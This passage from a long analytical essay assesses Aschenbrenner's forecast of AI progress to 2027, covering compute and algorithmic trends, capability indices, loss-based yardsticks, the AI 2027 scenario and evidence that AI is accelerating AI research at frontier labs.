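4. Meanwhile, developers will "unhobble" their models, which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. This will turn chatbots into agents that work like remote employees.
5. By 2027, AI systems will therefore plausibly be able to do an AI researcher's job.

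The growth rates come from measured trends, but the conclusion depends mostly on the school ages, the link between compute and ability, and the effect of unhobbling, which do not.

### Adding up the orders of magnitude

The end of 2027 is 4.8 years after GPT-4's release, so growth of 1 OOM a year gives a total close to 5 OOMs, compared with 4 over four years. The table compares Aschenbrenner's sums with the growth up to GPT-6 Astra, using the estimate of 9e26 FLOP for Astra's training and algorithmic gains of 3× to 6× a year.

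| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027, forecast | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 3.3 to 4.3 |

Astra came out 3.5 years after GPT-4, when the trend called for 3.5 OOMs. Effective compute is therefore about on schedule.

Adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) means multiplying the gain from compute by the gain from algorithms. This would overstate the combined gain if compute growth slowed, because some algorithmic gains appear only in bigger models. So far, though, the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing by roughly half an OOM a year.

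Double counting is harder to avoid. Aschenbrenner counts a gain as algorithmic efficiency if it improves the base model, meaning the model before any training on tasks or instructions, and as unhobbling otherwise. But the estimate of 6× a year comes from benchmark scores, which already reflect some unhobbling, so adding unhobbling to that estimate counts part of the progress twice.

### School ages as a scale

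GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, while GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on their own exams. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Random guessing scores 25%. The improvement was real, but MMLU couldn't measure another of the same size, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to around 93%.

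Age has no such ceiling, but it doesn't measure ability. A preschooler takes about 13 years to become a high-school senior, and another 13 years would make a 30-year-old, but people usually change much less between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17. Aschenbrenner instead expects the next jump to reach the level of a PhD or an expert. He may well be right, but the count of OOMs doesn't imply it.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique published by Lawfare, objected to the forecast's starting point, which compares GPT-4 to a high-school student. Students could do many things that GPT-4 couldn't, he argued, such as driving a car or doing arithmetic with long numbers, and they could be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. The best reply is that the forecast concerns work done on a computer, and that Aschenbrenner admits the comparison is flawed.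 That reply preserves the comparison, but if a model is far above a student at some tasks and far below at others, nobody can tell from "another jump of the same size" which tasks it will master next.

Other critics pointed out that preschoolers are impressive because they learn. A child keeps picking up new tools and social rules, while GPT-2's training ended before anyone used it. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers of 2027 to accumulate experience as they work, so his forecast requires this ability to appear by then, though no trend leads to it. His best evidence is that a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar and a dictionary in its prompt. But the model's weights didn't change, and Aschenbrenner concedes that developers had no good way to turn such learning into lasting skill.

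Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures capability gains in a better unit, the standard deviation (SD) of human performance. GPT-4 scored 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5 on the law school admission test, 0.5 higher on the SAT, 1.0 higher on the quantitative part of the GRE and 1.4 higher on the verbal part. Since GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, the essay estimates roughly 1 SD per OOM, with very large error bars. At that rate, five OOMs would add about 5 SDs, which is the distance from the median member of a profession of 2 million people to the best.

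This at least gives "another jump" a definite meaning. But the conversion relies heavily on exams, and a model can improve by a standard deviation on a law school admission test without becoming much more capable of practising law.

### Biological anchors

An older method estimates how much compute a sufficiently capable model would need, without grading existing models. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra took reference points from biology. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 1e24 FLOP between birth and adulthood, on Cotra's central estimate, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 1e41. Cotra assigned probabilities to these anchors and several in between, allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets, and got a median date of around 2050 for AI that transforms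 the economy. Two years later, Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute of a human childhood and did not produce such a system, so the lowest anchor was too low for the methods of 2023. The anchors also span 17 OOMs, which shows how little anyone knew about how much compute such a system would need.

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner argues similarly that if nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI needs, the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs, not years. He expects about 10 OOMs of growth this decade and much slower growth from the early 2030s, once the one-time gains from spending and chip design run out, so a large share of the probability falls in this decade. This seems a stronger argument than the one from school ages, because it doesn't require knowing what capabilities the next 5 OOMs will produce. It supports taking the whole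 decade seriously but gives no particular reason to choose 2027.

### What a lower prediction error implies

The smoothest trend in AI is the fall in loss, or prediction error. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty about the next token, so a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a coin toss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the company's internal measurements of its models' loss. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell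 from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the loss figures. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 often raised exam results from well below the median human to near the top. A further drop of 0.15 led to new mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the figures alone aren't enough to predict which ones.

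Trends in test scores can mislead too. When researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. They extrapolated the scaling trend and concluded that increasing model size and budgets would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. A year later, the best score was 50%. Aschenbrenner cites this forecast as a warning to sceptics, but it was itself an extrapolation, and it failed largely because methods changed.

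He answers the claim that only loss scales smoothly by citing OpenAI, which found a steady trend in performance on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute when it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. He argues that most abilities show a consistent trend when plotted the right way. This is a good answer for tasks on which weak models sometimes succeed, but it helps less with a job like AI research, where models had hardly any successes to plot in 2024.

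### Can unhobbling be counted in OOMs?

Aschenbrenner compares an early chatbot to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the chatbot work through the steps in writing, known as chain of thought, makes it better at maths without changing the base model. He also cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and scaffolding, which is software that makes a model plan, criticise and retry. His evidence for the size of these gains is expressed in several units.

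| Method | Gain | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Equal to a model over 100 times larger | Human ratings of answers |
| Chain of thought | Over 10× effective compute | Maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | From 2% to 14–23% solved | Real software problems |
| Better post-training, tools and scaffolding | From 5% to nearly 40% | Tasks for AI agents |
| 4 OOMs more thinking per problem | About 3 OOMs of training compute | Extrapolated from the board game Hex |

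Much of the argument depends on the last row. In 2024, a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens. Aschenbrenner equates that with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If the same ratio held for language models, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3.3 OOMs of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

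These figures can't be multiplied together, because a hundredfold gain in human ratings and a tenfold gain in maths don't make a thousandfold gain at anything. Some gains have no equivalent in compute, since no amount of training lets a model without internet access send an email. Aschenbrenner accepts that a single scale is hard to construct and leaves unhobbling out of his main graph, but he still judges it to be about as important as compute or algorithms. This part of the forecast therefore has no trend line to extrapolate.

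Critics complained that the idea also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because any failure of GPT-4 could be blamed on hobbling. That was a fair worry in June 2024, but Aschenbrenner also made a testable prediction that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct their own errors and think for much longer. Three months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work in much this way.

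Kannegieter argued that chain of thought and tools wouldn't be enough, because using them well requires a model to choose the right subquestions and recognise false information, and language models can't reason. The Riemann hypothesis is now hard evidence against the claim that they can't reason, because the training data contained no proof for a model to copy. Kannegieter also predicted that scale would not produce human-level AI within three years "without additional innovation". That prediction has held up much better, since reasoning training was such an innovation.

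### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To measure progress over several years, a forecaster needs a scale that doesn't run out when models master a particular test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) serves this purpose. It uses the method behind the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

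score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. C, D and α take the values that best fit all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as enough other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

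The scores alone do not determine a unique set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, a problem statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and Epoch AI then rescales the results for the public index. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between index scores are meaningful, and a model at 170 is not twice as capable as one at 85.

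Even the differences depend on the choice of the logistic curve. Some critics argue that benchmarks can only rank models, so there is no fact about whether progress has sped up. The best reply is that the index agrees fairly well with a measure in natural units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Across the models with both measures, capability on the ECI's underlying scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each extra unit on that scale multiplies the horizon by about 40.

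A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a test of software engineering than its capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse on a test of locating photographs, where Google's Gemini models did better. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method still explains 81% of the variation on average. A single number therefore summarises the available tests reasonably well, but those tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only a small part of paid work.

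### Why progress sped up

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning somewhat, because companies now turn most of their best base models into reasoning models.

A test of the frontier alone gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues found that the trend changed most in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40%, in October 2024. The two dates fall on either side of the first reasoning models, and such methods can't date a change much more precisely. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, the frontier test still detected one 38% of the time.

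In the Llama models, each OOM of training compute added about 0.39 units of capability, which lets us convert the growth rates into effective compute. The rate before April 2024, 0.352 units a year, corresponds to about 0.9 OOMs a year, close to the 1 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner got by adding compute and algorithms. The rate after April 2024 corresponds to about 1.8 OOMs a year. Because the Llama figure is uncertain, the earlier rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3 OOMs a year and the later one from 1.5 to 2.5, but the later rate is nearly double the earlier one whichever Llama figure is used.

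So the input trends accounted for progress until 2024, but only about half of it after that. On this rough conversion, the move to reasoning was equivalent to nearly 1 OOM a year. Unhobbling can apparently be expressed in OOMs, but only in retrospect and as an average over benchmarks.

Two OpenAI models show the effect most clearly. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, according to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That 15.5-point gap is large for two models with the same loss. Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's and added many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

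This shows that Aschenbrenner was right that unhobbling would matter, but it undermines his claim that the forecast needs only straight lines. The factors he could quantify contributed roughly what he expected, and unhobbling, which he couldn't quantify, contributed about as much again. A forecaster who relied only on the trendlines would therefore have predicted too little progress.

It is harder to know whether the faster rate can last. Reinforcement learning started as a very small share of training compute, and it can't grow faster than total budgets forever. Progress hasn't slowed yet. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The 20-point gain is approximate, since Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Pretraining has also started to contribute again. OpenAI's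 pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but Pachocki says it fell much faster in 2026, to below 0.8.

Individual models are weak evidence of a further change in trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether a faster trend has begun. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, fell within the error bars of the old trend. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and never set the frontier, so its result doesn't rule out a faster trend.

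### The 2027 forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner described a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn how things are done there, use a computer as a person does, and work on its own for weeks to complete a large project. He predicted it would arrive by a date that is still a year away.

The closest test of this is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

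A score of 100% is too high a bar, because even a second human professional would not match the first on every project. But an employer could hardly replace a freelancer with a system that falls short on most assignments. Each project also starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, so the projects don't test whether an agent gets better at a job after a month in it. Aschenbrenner called this the onboarding problem and considered it one of the three main things to fix.

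AI has gone well past the forecast in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the checking software and its library of proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got further than Alpöge had, and few people with PhDs could have contributed as much as Claude did.

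| Part of the forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outperforming experts | Met in parts of mathematics |
| Completing projects alone | Met for about two-fifths of the freelance projects tested |
| Learning a job over months | Not shown by these tests |
| Doing all of an AI researcher's work | OpenAI's target is March 2028 |

This unevenness makes the school-age scale a poor measure, since no stage of human education produces someone who can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't complete most freelance jobs. It casts less doubt on Aschenbrenner's date. Altman's target for a fully automated AI researcher, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, is only three months later. Aschenbrenner's prediction looked extreme in 2024 and now looks perhaps a little early, although a company's target is not a neutral forecast.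 AI still seems unlikely to replace every remote worker by the end of 2027, because that would require the same reliability in hundreds of occupations where results are hard to check.

### The dispute over a single yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, and pass each limit only once they have adequate safeguards, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity.

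Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier. In his view, a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. This is close to Aschenbrenner's distinction between raw ability and hobbling. A limit on perplexity also counts algorithmic improvements automatically, whereas a limit on training compute becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but was not sure that perplexity was the right measure.

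Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The scores of GPT-4o and o1 strongly support this objection. A limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as the same, even though o1 was about a year ahead at the usual pace of progress. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

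Such a limit could also lead companies to put their compute into reinforcement learning instead of lowering their loss further, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki partly anticipates these problems by proposing to combine loss with other measurements, but the limit would then depend largely on those other measurements.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company is not equivalent to 0.8 at the other. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could make losses comparable by testing every company's base models on the same secret text. They would still need a second measure for what reinforcement learning adds. Benchmark indices like the ECI are the obvious choice, although companies can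 train for benchmarks too.

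## What changes if AI does the research

Algorithmic progress depends on how much research people do. If AI systems could do that research, a company could add AI researchers much faster than it can hire human ones, and progress might speed up. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason some forecasters predict faster progress than past trends suggest.

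In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is 5 orders of magnitude, and the researchers would have to work at least ten times as fast as today's.

### Copies, speed and the share of the work

Aschenbrenner expected a leading company to have tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of nearly 170 million people working around the clock. He rounds this to 200 million and sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers. The number of chips is realistic, since OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have 27 million two years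 later if that number grew 4× a year. But OpenAI also needs many of those chips to serve customers.

A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed, for example a million AI researchers that each think 100 times as fast as a person. Speed helps because research is partly sequential, and what to try next depends on earlier results. Thinking faster doesn't shorten training runs.

The share of the work that AI can do matters more than either number. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. Automating 70% of the work speeds research up 3.3×, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts this point and sketches a gradual start, with a speed-up of 1.5× to 2× in 2026 or 2027, over 3× a year later and over 10× in 2028 or 2029.

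### Labour and compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A standard economic formula shows how much this could hold them back:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, all relative to today's levels. The weight a sets how much labour matters. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Lᵃ × K^(1 − a).

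Suppose labour rises a hundredfold, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. If they are easy to substitute for each other (σ = 2, so ρ = 0.5), research speeds up by a factor of (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² ≈ 30. If they are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1), the factor is only 1 / (0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100× labour | Time for 5 OOMs | Pace with 1,000,000× labour |
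|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 30× | 4 months | 250,000× |
| 1 | 10× | 1 year | 1,000× |
| 0.5 (hard) | 2× | 5 years | 2× |

In the bottom row, the number of AI researchers hardly matters, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. Aschenbrenner replies that his argument requires only a tenfold speed-up from a roughly million-fold increase in labour. Automated researchers could think for much longer before each experiment, avoid bugs and do more of their testing on small models. His argument is plausible for many improvements, but less so for those that appear only in large models.

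The times in the table also assume that ideas don't get harder to find. If A is the efficiency of algorithms, a simple way to include this is

growth rate of A = θ × R / A^β

where θ is a constant and β says how quickly new ideas become scarce. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, then with σ = 1 and equal weights R rises with the square root of A. Growth keeps accelerating only if β is below 0.5. Otherwise, automation gives a burst of progress that fades unless the company also adds compute. Nobody has measured β or σ well enough to rule out either outcome.

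### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* assigns dates to the steps in this loop. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail made the whole less likely.

The compute supplement forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25× a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, with about a fifth held by the leading company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain. If recent sales trends continue, the stock will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, slightly earlier than forecast. Training runs, however, are behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain had trained a model with 1e27 FLOP by late 2025. GPT-6 Astra roughly reached that level in September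 2026.

The scenario's central quantity is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would if researchers had no help from AI. A multiplier of 3 means that each week brings three weeks' worth of unassisted progress. The multiplier doesn't apply to growth in training compute, so total progress speeds up by less. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 2 late that year and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier is still only about 4, because coding is one part of research.

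| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier in the takeoff supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The supplement gets its later dates by estimating how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing by the multiplier as it rises. People might need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If the multiplier rises steadily from 25 to 250 during that step, it takes between three and four months. The arithmetic is sound, but the 19 years is a guess about work nobody has done, and no measured trend supports it. Chinese theft of a model and US government intervention also affect the story, which has one ending where the race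 continues and another where OpenBrain slows down.

### Criticism of the timeline model

The date of the first milestone came from a separate model, which partly extrapolated METR's time horizons. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of that model, mainly criticizing a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45, months. The curve therefore reaches any horizon in under four years, wherever it starts.

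The data then have little effect on the forecast. Starting from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, such a curve reaches tasks that take a working month after about 28 months. Starting from tasks a thousand times shorter, which take under a second, it gets there in 39 months. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add 45 months instead of 11. This doesn't show that the date is wrong, but it is a serious flaw in a forecast that presents itself as an extrapolation, because the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

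The forecasters now concede much of this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend should curve. Lifland had distrusted the original model enough to forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, although the model gave December 2028.

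Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has preferred a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially until AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI ones. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20× at the point of automation. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automation in May 2028.

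This method is easier to understand, but it's still very sensitive to its starting point. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2× moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported in April, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, moves it to about May 2027.

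### Can AI agents do research on their own?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data have shifted away from what a model was trained on. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

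The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this point had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents failed at judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

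The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Two questions are also a very small sample, although repeating one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software reproduced nearly all the failures. More importantly, a company doesn't have to use agents this way. It can let AI do the engineering while people choose the questions and decide when to give up. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score, which agents do much better.

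### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and sent a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, to the company for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

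Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is much less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can partly check the measured speed-up, but they have to take the 80% on trust.

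Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply for research labour. If compute and algorithms normally contribute half of progress each, and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2× to 3× to allow for uncertainty. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4× to 9×. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate of the increase in labour for today is 10×.

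Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×, which seems to agree. But METR (2026) had argued in May that Anthropic's earlier staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The match is reassuring only if staff have since become better at judging this.

The result also bears on how easily labour can replace compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress at fixed compute, so labour alone could not triple it. If METR is right, either labour replaces compute more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's researchers also got more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that they got more compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, and counting those chips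 reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, as METR guesses, AI labour accounts for 44% of it. Tadepalli's objection seems strong. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes statistics that include how a company allocates its compute. A few years of that data would help to settle the matter.

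Anthropic has also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people still lead most of the work, AI could speed up research substantially despite the failures of fully autonomous agents.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first moved their dates back and then brought them forward again. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By August their range was 70% to 90%. Some predictions about events had failed by then, including one that the Chinese government would make an effort to consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

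| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

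The two dates for the automated coder come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the last change is larger than it looks.

METR's report was the main reason for that change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, based on 80% of METR's acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They now put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

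One estimate puts the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. That lead seems too long if algorithms normally contribute half of progress, because a total speed-up of 1.7× then corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress, which lies between the scenario's values for late 2026 and January 2027.

The forecasters were right to take such a surprise seriously, but their new dates depend heavily on one company and on evidence few people have seen. If AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as in the calculation above, the speed-up due to AI is 1.4× instead of 1.7×. Combining METR's 80% with its estimate for all developers gives 1.3×. Once converted to algorithmic progress, either figure would be within or close to the range Aschenbrenner's schedule implies for this stage, but neither would justify such a sharp revision.

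### What an acceleration would look like in the data

If AI is speeding up research, capabilities should rise faster without a matching increase in the growth of compute. The effect should appear first at companies that use AI most heavily in their own research, and in models they haven't yet released. It should also keep growing. A single invention can speed up progress for a while, as reasoning training did in 2024, even if AI did none of the research. A steeper line on a capability index is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

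The public ECI shows a modest acceleration. The record score rose by about 20 points in the past year, 1.4 times the usual 14 a year, though the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score alone means the ratio could be between 1.1 and 1.6. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4. Small accelerations are hard to detect on the ECI because a 1.3× speed-up adds only about 4 points in a year, roughly the possible error in one model's score.

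The change is clearer in Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to 1.9×. This fits the expected pattern, although outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

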